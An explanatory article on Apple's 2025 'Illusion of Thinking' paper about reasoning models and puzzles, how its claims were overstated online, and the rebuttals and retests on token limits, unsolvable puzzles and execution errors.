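# Mehrdad Farajtabar's X thread on Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper

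## What the thread said, and what others made of it

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, is a research paper from Apple about reasoning models, which are AI language models that write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Mehrdad Farajtabar, one of its six authors, announced it in June 2025 in a thread, or series of linked posts, on the social network X. The researchers gave several models increasingly hard versions of four logic puzzles and concluded that the models fail to develop "generalizable" problem-solving, roughly meaning methods that keep working as the problems grow. Within days, the stronger claim that Apple had proved AI models do not reason at all was spreading much further than the paper.

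Farajtabar is a research scientist and team lead at Apple. He joined the company in August 2022 after four years at Google DeepMind, according to The Org's profile *Mehrdad Farajtabar*. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Georgia Tech in 2018. He is listed last of the paper's six authors. Shojaee and Mirzadeh are credited as equal contributors, and Shojaee did the work during an internship at Apple. Apple released the paper on 6 June, according to S&P Global (2025), and the first version appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, on 7 June.

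### The terms

A language model reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is often a piece of a word. A standard model answers more or less directly, but developers train a reasoning model to write at length before answering, trying out steps and sometimes rejecting them. Shojaee and colleagues call such a system a "large reasoning model", or LRM. The text it writes before its answer is the reasoning trace, and the tokens in that trace are thinking tokens. Shojaee and colleagues measure a model's effort by counting its thinking tokens. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response.

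The first reasoning model of this type was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Quanta Magazine explained in July 2026 that such systems are still language models, which generate the extra text and then take it back in as input. Some products come with and without reasoning, which makes the two easy to compare. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without thinking, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base as its standard model, V3.

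Researchers disagree about how far to trust a trace as a record of a model's thought. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, quoted in Quanta Magazine, calls the intermediate tokens "mumblings". A trace shows which candidate solutions the model wrote down, but it may not explain why the model arrived at its answer. Much of the dispute over the word "reasoning" is about whether it does.

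### What the authors claimed

Press reports quoted the paper rather than the thread, and no transcript of Farajtabar's posts or count of their views turns up outside X. The first version of the paper is therefore the best guide to what the authors claimed that June. Its introduction lists the findings in order.

The thread first reports that reasoning models fail to generalize, with performance falling to zero once a puzzle passes a certain complexity. With equal compute, standard models do better on easy puzzles, reasoning models do better on moderately hard ones, and both fail completely on the hardest. Near the point of failure, reasoning models start to write fewer thinking tokens although they have plenty of budget left. In their reasoning traces for easy puzzles, a correct solution often appears early, but the model then continues through wrong alternatives. On harder puzzles the correct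 solution appears late, and past the complexity threshold it does not appear. A list of contributions further down includes the finding that supplying an explicit algorithm did not help the models.

"The Illusion of Thinking" states its first finding twice. In the introduction's account of the results, the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". In the list of contributions, they "still fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", with no mention of planning tasks. The second version still limits the claim by naming o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking as examples and placing the collapse "beyond certain complexities".

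The missing phrase still matters, because the shorter sentence is a broader claim than the experiments support. Each of the four puzzles asks for a sequence of legal moves from a starting position to a goal, which "planning tasks" describes fairly well. "Problem-solving" alone also covers proofs, programs, medical diagnosis and much else. "The Illusion of Thinking" also reports results on three sets of mathematics problems, and these, if anything, count against the broader claim, since the reasoning models matched the standard ones on one set and beat them on the other two.

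The authors were more cautious elsewhere. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", a sentence Tech Brew (2025) quoted. They also conceded that the puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", as Information Age reported. Neither caution appears in the abstract, which is all that many readers read. It ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", a line that Shojaee and colleagues softened for the version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

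None of these sentences amounts to a claim that the models do not reason. The closest passage in the introduction is a question about whether the models are capable of generalizable reasoning or are "leveraging different forms of pattern matching."

### From a question to a proof

Ruben Hassid, who posts about AI on X, gave an answer that the authors had not given. He wrote that Apple had "just proved" that models such as Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini "don't actually reason at all", and added, "They just memorize patterns really well." In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, put the post at 12 million views. The notes to AI Explained's podcast episode *Apple's 'AI Can't Reason' Claim Seen By 13M+* give 13.7 million, probably a later reading of the same counter. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so neither figure shows how many people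 read the post, but both are far larger than the usual audience of a research preprint.

Hassid got some details of the study wrong but the main points right. The study used puzzles instead of the usual mathematics tests, accuracy fell to zero, and the models used fewer tokens on harder problems.

Farajtabar wrote that the models cut their effort "despite having unlimited budget", but the Claude and DeepSeek models had a budget of 64,000 tokens, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls "adequate". He also wrote that the models could not solve harder problems however much computing power they had. The experiments could not have shown this, since the Claude and DeepSeek models never had a budget above 64,000 tokens. He described the puzzles as problems that "these models had never seen before", but one of the four is the Tower of Hanoi, a classic game in which the player moves a stack of disks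 between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Descriptions of it are all over the web. "The Illusion of Thinking" claims that its puzzles avoid the contamination common in established benchmarks, where test questions and answers leak into the text on which developers train their models.

The opening of the post, as Mowshowitz reproduced it, also leaves out the medium-difficulty puzzles, where reasoning models beat standard ones. That result makes it harder to claim that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". One could still argue that the extra text helps but isn't reasoning, but that depends on how reasoning is defined, which can't be settled by puzzle scores.

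Other people copied Hassid's post more or less whole. On Lemmy, a link-sharing forum, the user AbuTahir used his first two sentences word for word as the headline of a link, which drew 875 upvotes, 43 downvotes and 348 comments. The newsletter AI Operator repeated his claim on 10 June. The same issue correctly reported that reasoning models do better at medium complexity, but it listed OpenAI's o1 among the models tested. "The Illusion of Thinking" reports results for o3-mini, a different OpenAI model, and none for o1.

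Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist at Lux Capital, posted his own thread about the paper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quoted it at the start of his column *A knockout blow for LLMs?* Marcus's claim was narrower than Hassid's. He wrote that the models fail to reason "reliably" beyond the kinds of problem they were trained on. VentureBeat reported that many people on X took the findings as a high-profile admission that language models are still glorified autocomplete.

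### The headlines, and the timing

The press quickly took up the strong version. On 8 June the blog Daring Fireball published *Apple Researchers Publish Paper on the Limits of Reasoning Models*, and added in the headline that the models are "Not Really 'Reasoning' at All". The paper's abstract appeared directly below the headline and contains no such statement. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) had a more careful headline, but it gave the "take-home" as pattern matching "rather than genuine reasoning capabilities", which presented the authors' question as their result.

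Windows Central's *Apple researchers claim OpenAI's o3 model is an "illusion of thinking"* wrongly says that Apple singled out OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini. The paper's introduction mentions both, along with o1, as examples of reasoning models, but the OpenAI model in the experiments was the smaller o3-mini, and the paper reports no results for Gemini. The mistake is easy to make from the paper's first page, but it is serious because critics soon argued that o3 would have done better.

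Tech Brew reported that Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about AI, said people were "vastly" overstating the paper's conclusions. 9to5Mac rejected the idea that the paper had "exposed" language models, but thought it was valuable because it helped clarify what they are.

Kevin Bryan and Mowshowitz disagreed about who was to blame for inflating the paper's claims. Bryan, an economist whom Mowshowitz quoted, called the authors good and the media's interpretation "just wrong", since the paper cannot show that reasoning is only pattern matching. Mowshowitz thought the work itself seemed fine, but said the abstract already laid out the misleading story that the press then repeated. The text partly supports him. "Proved", "at all" and "memorize" were Hassid's words, but the authors chose the title and the closing doubt about "true reasoning capabilities", and a journalist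 who read only those could have come away with much the same story.

A reader whose remarks appear with Mowshowitz's post offered another explanation. Machine-learning researchers habitually make the largest claims they can in a preprint, and their colleagues know to discount them. The public does not, and it gives more weight to Apple's name on a paper than specialists do.

The timing also helped. The paper came out days before WWDC, Apple's annual developer conference, when Apple was behind its rivals in AI. Information Age pointed out that Apple had no publicly available reasoning model, and MacRumors cited a Bloomberg report that the company would play down AI at the event. Some people inferred that Apple's lag explained the paper's timing. In a comic sketch that accompanies Mowshowitz's post, Apple's chief executive rushes out the study because the new Siri is not ready.

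The coverage contains no evidence for this beyond the dates, and the author list makes it less likely. The same reader thought the paper was an intern's project hosted by an Apple researcher, which is also a guess, although Shojaee's internship is on record. The reader added that large companies put out dozens of such preprints a month without necessarily agreeing with their conclusions.

### Two Apple papers in one claim

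The phrase "pattern matching" had been linked to this group's work before. In October 2024 Farajtabar posted a thread about *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper in which he and his colleagues changed the names and numbers in grade-school mathematics questions to see whether language models could still answer them. ML Anthology's *Farajtabar, Mehrdad* lists six authors for that paper, and four of them (Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Samy Bengio and Farajtabar) also wrote the puzzle study. The reception was similar. IBM's *AI's mathematical mirage* presented the 2024 paper as a challenge to the idea that AI can reason, and quoted a commentator who wondered whether GPT-4, which had done better than the other models, was "still just doing pattern matching".

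People cite the two studies as one, though they used different tests and mostly different models. The security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech wrote in *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too* (2025) that both had argued that language models "do not reason" and only match statistical patterns. That description of the puzzle study matches Hassid's version of its claim. Anyone quoting Farajtabar on pattern matching therefore needs to check when he said it before using it as a statement about the puzzles.

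The strong claim came back in 2026, when a thread on X recirculated the paper and gentic.news, a site that labels its output as AI-generated, published *Apple Paper Argues LLMs Show 'Illusion of Thinking'*. According to that article, Apple's authors argue that models "like GPT-4 and Claude" have no genuine reasoning ability, but GPT-4 was not in the puzzle experiments. The article attributes the evidence to "formal reasoning benchmarks", although the authors used puzzles because they distrusted the established benchmarks. It also says the paper "lacks new empirical evidence", but the authors ran each model 25 times on every puzzle instance.

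A copy of the gentic.news page shows seven views after eight hours. The article then appeared under the same headline on DEV Community, a site for programmers. Whatever produced the article may have confused the two Apple papers, as MalwareTech had. That could explain the mistake about GPT-4, which did feature in the coverage of *GSM-Symbolic*.

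## Accuracy collapse: what the four puzzles measured

Hassid's post and the paper's abstract both rest on one measurement, the share of puzzles a model solves at each puzzle size. "Accuracy collapse" means that this share falls to zero or near zero beyond some size. The fall is real, but some of the zeros in the paper's first version were unavoidable for any model.

### The puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, which the researchers could raise step by step while the rules stayed the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, N is the number of disks. The procedure for moving a stack to another peg is the same at every size. The player moves all the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, then puts the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

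Checker Jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The player has to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but can never move back. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and 2N slides cover the remaining distance. The total is (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 35 for five checkers of each colour.

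River Crossing is an old puzzle, better known as "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". In the Apple version, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger groups. Three pairs need only 11 crossings, but a solver has to search for them because many moves that look sensible break the rule or lead back to an earlier position.

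In Blocks World, the player starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and must merge them into one stack in a set, alternating order, with one empty space to work in. Only the top block of a stack can move. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

### How the researchers marked an answer

Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle instance 25 times, using a setting that lets a model's answers vary between runs. One program extracted the list of moves from each answer, and a simulator played them in order. For the Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checked that each move specified a real peg with a disk on it, took the top disk, and did not place it on a smaller one.

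A single illegal move failed the whole answer. A model that got 254 of 255 moves right scored the same as a model that wrote nothing. But the simulator accepted solutions that were longer than necessary if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

The prompts also contained worked examples to show the required format. The Tower of Hanoi example is a complete solution for three disks. The River Crossing example is a complete solution for two pairs, the smallest size tested, so the prompt for that test contained its answer.

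### The three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared the reasoning and standard versions of the Claude and DeepSeek models. They also compared each pair using the same number of tokens, which gave the standard model more attempts, and they counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct.

In the three regimes, standard models do best on easy puzzles, reasoning models do best on medium ones, and both fail on hard ones. The claim about easy puzzles is weaker in the results section than in the abstract: standard models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models also reached larger puzzle sizes before their accuracy fell to zero.

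The Tower of Hanoi gives the clearest numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on five disks. Reasoning models still solved more than half of the instances that needed about 100 moves, a length that falls between the six-disk and seven-disk puzzles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was down to 18.2% at eight disks and had collapsed by nine. Claude's reasoning traces contained almost no correct solutions for puzzles with eight or more disks.

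Errors came much sooner in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking failed at three pairs, usually after about four correct moves, whereas its first mistake on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi often came around move 100. Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within each puzzle, but solution length did not predict difficulty well across puzzles. In one trace in the paper's appendix, a model gets even the two-pair puzzle wrong. It rejects a legal position as a violation, then accepts an illegal one and treats the puzzle as solved.

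Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had not memorized River Crossing examples with more than two pairs because such examples are scarce on the web. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, reproduced part of the study and disagreed. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he pointed out that three-pair solutions are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. His explanation was that the Tower of Hanoi needs only a fixed procedure, while River Crossing needs a search through many possible moves.

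Chan also found some support for the authors' suspicion about memory. Models did much better on three pairs when he called the puzzle "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals" instead of using actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the trace never reached it, which suggests the model was recalling a solution. The unfamiliar wording may therefore have tested problem-solving better than the familiar wording would have.

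The boundaries between the regimes are less informative than the curves. Hongsup Shin (2025), who wrote up the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club, objected that "The Illusion of Thinking" defines easy, medium and hard by how the models performed, with no independent measure of difficulty. "Medium" is then the range in which reasoning models are ahead, and a better model would move it.

### A joke that became the best-known rebuttal

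The most widely shared attack on these measurements, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), began as a joke. Lawsen argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. The paper is dated 10 June, four days after Apple's release. Its subtitle calls it a comment on Shojaee and colleagues, hence the short name "the Comment".

Alex Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the main mistake in River Crossing. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the first version listed it as first author under the name "C. Opus". The second version, dated 16 June, lists Lawsen as the sole author. He explains in a footnote that he thought Claude had earned first authorship, but that arXiv's policies do not allow it.

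The Decoder reported that Lawsen had never meant the Comment as a genuine rebuttal and described it as a joke filled with errors. He called its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quoted an essay in which Lawsen said he realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about the same quality. Readers therefore could not tell his satire from serious submissions.

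The Comment spread faster than the news that it was a joke. Marcus complained in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that many people were still circulating it as if it were serious. In November, Shin discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers. He added a correction six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic alerted him.

Some of the errors were substantial. The first version assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again at every step of its thinking. A 64,000-token limit would then run out at six or seven disks, very close to where the models failed, which makes the collapse look like a lack of space. Readers pointed out that models do not work this way, and Lawsen rewrote the section. He also corrected the number of tokens per move from five to ten, and softened the claim that the Tower of Hanoi experiments "systematically exceed" the models'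 output limits to "risk exceeding" them. Even in the second version, the reference list gives the Apple paper the arXiv number of the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

A joke can contain a correct argument, so none of this settles whether the Comment's objections are right. One of its two main objections to the measurement fails at the puzzle sizes that matter, and the other is correct.

### Token limits

The first objection is that the models did not have enough tokens to write out the answer. Lawsen's corrected figure of ten tokens per move makes this easy to check.

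| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

With 13 or more disks, no Claude or DeepSeek model could have written a full solution within its token budget, however well it could reason about the puzzle. The first version of the Apple paper included results for 15 or more disks, but the zeros there are not evidence about reasoning. The budget is already tight at 12 disks, because the prompt instructed models to include complete lists of moves while exploring solutions, and a model that writes the list once in its trace and once in its answer needs about 82,000 tokens.

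The models failed at eight or nine disks, though, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the budget. Lawsen conceded in the second version that the collapse comes well before the limit. He then raised different objections, about why a model fails to write a list that would fit. He argued that models cut their answers short because they wrongly predict that they will run out of space, and that they did well when he asked for a program instead of a list.

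Shojaee and colleagues gave much the same answer in the revised version of November 2025. They limited the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks and pointed out that accuracy collapses with fewer disks than that. This removes the impossible sizes but does not change the main result for this puzzle.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The second objection, which is simpler and more damaging, is that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. With a three-person boat, six or more pairs cannot cross without breaking the rule. The first version of "The Illusion of Thinking" used a three-person boat for every group of more than three pairs and reported results for six or more pairs, so it counted models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles.

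*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states when the puzzle has a solution. A two-person boat can get at most three pairs across, and a three-person boat at most five. With room for four or more people, any number of pairs can cross. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports the same limits from a computer check, which found solutions for every number of pairs tested once the boat holds four.

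A fourth seat makes such a difference because it lets two complete pairs cross together. One pair then brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, so nobody can break the rule. A smaller boat has no room for two pairs, so people have to travel without their partners.

For a while there was some doubt about the size of the boat used in the paper. A commenter on Chan's post noticed that the appendix mentions a three-person boat for groups of up to five, which could mean that larger groups had a larger boat. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading of the appendix, but the main text specifies three seats for all the larger groups and never mentions a four-person boat.

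In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They referred to changed "puzzle dynamics", which understates the fact that the excluded puzzles cannot be solved. The phrase would be fair if they meant that six pairs need a bigger boat, because a four-person boat makes the puzzle different and much easier.

The Comment overstated its case here too. Lawsen wrote that models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he showed no transcript in which a model did so. The models also failed on solvable puzzles. Three pairs can cross in a two-person boat, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking could not find the 11-crossing solution. River Crossing has only four solvable sizes, from two pairs to five, and the prompt contains the answer to the smallest. That is enough to show that the model was bad at this puzzle, but it is weak evidence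 for a threshold beyond which a working method breaks down.

### Other changes in the revised version

Lawsen raised a smaller problem with the instructions. The Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum" sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A computer can easily find a reasonably short solution, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method does it quickly in every case. A model that followed the instructions may have spent its effort on a harder problem than the one the researchers graded. The Checker Jumping prompt also said "minimum", but this makes no difference because checkers cannot move backward, so every solution has the same length. The revised version drops "minimum" from the prompts.

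Shojaee and colleagues also reported in the revision that they filter answers by format before scoring them. This may explain why DeepSeek-R1 has a score of 18.2%. With 25 answers, every score should be a multiple of 4%, but 4 correct answers out of 22, or 2 out of 11, would give 18.2%. Filtering can make the test fairer if it removes answers that the extraction program could not read. It also means that some points on the curves are based on fewer than 25 answers, and that the score depends partly on which answers the researchers chose to leave out.

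### Retests on solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept Apple's prompts almost unchanged, ran each setting ten times and used only solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude had failed to solve. With a four-person boat it solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. It did worst with four and especially five pairs in a three-person boat, where it also used the most tokens.

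The 100-pair result doesn't refute the Apple paper. With a four-seat boat, taking two pairs over and bringing one pair back gets 100 pairs across in 197 crossings, and a model that has found this routine only has to repeat it. The result does show that a reasoning model can write out nearly 200 correct moves in a row. The small puzzles with a three-seat boat test search better, and Gemini struggled with those. Gemini is also a different model from the ones Apple tested, so its success doesn't show that Apple mismeasured Claude or DeepSeek.

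Their Tower of Hanoi test bears more directly on the token objection. The researchers asked for a few moves at a time instead of the whole solution, and started each new request from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, so the output limit could not matter. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to have trouble at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

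Newer models can solve larger versions of some puzzles before they fail. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, working alone, solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing length. This is an average over many sizes, so accuracy could still collapse on the largest.

In the broadest retest, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues gave six reasoning models nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four. They also found sharp drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 percentage points, but they define collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls most steeply, while Apple defines it as the size beyond which accuracy is zero. Every declining curve has a steepest point, so finding one does not by itself show that a model failed suddenly.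 On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed stable as the difficulty rose, while the other four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed between the second and sixth levels.

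## Falling effort and long move lists: failure to plan or failure to execute

A model can fail a puzzle because it never finds a method that works, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good one. Apple's simulator scores both as zero. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use "planning" for deciding which steps to take and in what order, and "execution" for carrying them out. They argue that Apple's researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. The distinction bears on two of the Apple paper's most surprising results, that the models wrote less when the puzzles became too hard and that they did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

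### Thinking tokens rise, then fall

Shojaee and colleagues counted thinking tokens for o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, mostly with plenty of their token budget left. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

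"The Illusion of Thinking" describes this fall in effort as "a fundamental scaling limitation" in how the models think. The data show that the models stopped with tokens unused, but not why they stopped. They therefore don't establish that the limitation is "fundamental", which implies that no change of prompt or training would make the models continue.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, proposed a simpler explanation after trying some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. Given ten disks, R1 calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all manually "is impossible", and looked for a shortcut but did not find one. With fewer disks it did go through the moves, but only after a paragraph or two about how tedious this would be, even when Goedecke had told it to work through the whole sequence. He concluded that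 beyond eight or nine disks the test measures whether a model can invent a way to avoid working through the moves, rather than whether it can work through them.

Lawsen made a similar argument, citing an output an X user had posted in which a model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution and wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The output is weaker evidence about effort because it concerns the length of the answer, while Apple counted the tokens before the answer.

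Kevin Bryan, the economist who had defended the researchers against the press, suggested that such behaviour might come from training (Edwards, 2025, *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems*). Someone who gets five minutes for an hour's work will probably offer an approximation, and Bryan said that developers train reasoning models to do the same through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. According to Bryan, accuracy keeps rising with more tokens in almost every field, but developers limit the number of tokens so that models don't overthink simple questions. He did not specify the benchmarks behind the claim about accuracy.

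If Bryan is right, the fall in tokens is a tendency that developers could train away. Goedecke's evidence fits Bryan's account, but it comes from one model, and Goedecke said he would concede the point if other models' traces looked different. OpenAI does not show the traces of o3-mini, the model whose effort fell most, so nobody outside the company can check them.

### Do the models give up?

If a model fails because it declines to write a long list, it should succeed when each answer is short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues came close to testing this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Its token use per request fell at about eight disks, where it also began to fail, so effort can fall even when the answer is short. When two copies of the model took turns, token use stayed high although they made no progress, so a model can also fail without reducing its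 effort.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) let models stop partway through a puzzle without penalty. They gave models the solution strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, let them write as many moves as they chose, and then started a new prompt from the position they had reached. Models generally did worse this way than when they had to produce exactly one move per prompt, though GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles. This suggests that reluctance to write wasn't the only problem, since the models were free to stop and resume.

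The first mistakes in Apple's data also suggest that giving up is not the whole explanation. A model that stops early leaves a correct but unfinished list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report wrong moves long before the end. A model looking for a shortcut could also make wrong moves, so this does not rule out Goedecke's version.

Outside the puzzles, the evidence on effort is mixed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that in failed attempts at mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6's token use fell from 101,700 at the easiest of four difficulty levels to 73,900 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The models also switched strategy more often per thousand tokens, which the paper interprets as giving up on individual lines of reasoning sooner. Effort can therefore fall as problems get harder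 in newer models too, even when the task doesn't require a list of hundreds of moves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 25 models used on average 1.23 times as many tokens when they were wrong as when they were right. GPT-5 used 86% more when it was wrong. This makes stopping early look unusual, but the comparison pools problems of different difficulty, so a model could use more tokens on its failures overall and still use fewer on the hardest problems.

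A more direct test would train one model to persist and then check whether its accuracy recovered at eight to ten disks. Goedecke expected that prompting or further training could achieve this. The fall in tokens is a solid observation, but its cause remains open until someone runs that test on the models Apple used.

### The supplied algorithm

In a separate experiment, Shojaee and colleagues added an algorithm in pseudocode to the usual prompt. They expected this to help, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one. But the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Edwards reported that Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, argued that this result showed "their process is not logical and intelligent".

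The pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move. Goedecke objected that supplying it adds nothing, because the method appears many times in the models' training data. The Apple paper's appendix supports him with a two-disk trace in which Claude gives the standard method without having been given it. If the models already have the method, supplying it cannot help, and the failure must be in execution, which is a real weakness but not an inability to find a solution.

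Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection in the revised version by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping. That puzzle has shorter solutions, the models fail earlier on it, and its algorithm is probably less familiar. Again, the pseudocode made no meaningful difference, and they concluded that the models generally have trouble executing logical steps.

The pseudocode printed for Checker Jumping does not support that conclusion. It describes a backtracking search, in which the model tries a slide and a jump for every checker and backs up when a line of play leads nowhere. Unlike the Tower of Hanoi prompt, it does not specify which move to choose. A model that follows it faithfully still has to explore dead ends and keep track of them, and may need many more steps than the 24 moves in the solution for four checkers of each colour.

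Pushkin and Abbé gave their models a more useful strategy. They listed the arrangements from which the puzzle can no longer be solved and told the models to make any legal move that avoids them, which requires looking only one move ahead. Apple could have answered Goedecke much better with such a prompt, although Pushkin and Abbé's models also failed on large boards.

### When small errors look like a collapse

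Even with a correct plan, a model is more likely to make a mistake in a longer solution. If it makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n moves correctly with probability p^n.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 98% per move | Success at 99% | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 53% | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 28% | 53% | 94% |
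| 7 | 127 | 8% | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.6% | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost no eight-disk ones, with no change in its ability. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Apple's data do not fit a steady error rate, however. On eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40 according to one passage of the revised version, and about move 50 according to another. If those figures are averages, they imply an error rate of 2 to 2.5% per move. A model with that rate would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Conversely, a model that solves 96% of five-disk puzzles errs on about 0.13% of moves, and at that rate it should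 solve about 71% of eight-disk puzzles.

The error rate might instead rise as the list gets longer, which would explain why models get through 31 moves but fail in the next 20. But reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that needed about 100 moves. Even if those puzzles had only six disks, solving them took at least 63 correct moves in a row. With eight disks, the typical run had failed by move 50. These figures come from several models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that puzzle size affects even the early moves. Goedecke's account would predict this, since a model that abandons the step-by-step method for a shortcut could go wrong at any point.

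Shojaee and colleagues also emphasize that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. They see this as inconsistent use of a method. But even with a constant error rate per move, the position of the first mistake varies widely from run to run, so isolated examples are weak evidence of inconsistency.

River Crossing is the clearest case of a failure that small errors cannot explain. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete the 11 crossings for three pairs about 90% of the time, but Claude usually failed at around the fourth. Failing that early implies an error rate of about one in four per move, and calling this a slip in execution assumes that the model had a correct plan. Sinha and colleagues infer that models know the plan from the many steps they follow correctly. That is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, but not for a puzzle where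 the model goes wrong almost at once. Goedecke later added a note to his post saying that the best objection to it was that it neglected puzzles that need few moves but where models still fail early.

### The temperature-zero test

Some critics blamed the collapse on randomness in how models generate text. A model normally draws each token from a range of likely ones, so over a long list of moves it will occasionally draw a bad one. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 this way and it still collapsed. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with normal sampling and none at temperature zero. On four-block Blocks World puzzles, it solved 44.1% with normal sampling and collapsed at temperature zero.

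The test makes random draws unlikely to be the main cause. It does not rule out accumulating errors, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong. The further claim that sampling "helps delay collapse" is harder to justify. Repeated runs at temperature zero produce nearly the same answer, so the test provides little more than one attempt at each puzzle size. If a model succeeds 18.2% of the time with sampling, a single failure at temperature zero is not surprising.

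### Later tests of long execution

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Models without thinking were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models can therefore fail at execution even when the plan is known.

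The researchers also found that when they inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models became more likely to get later totals wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not. This effect may therefore explain little about the reasoning models Apple tested, although Apple asked for the whole solution in one response, while this experiment spread the work over many turns.

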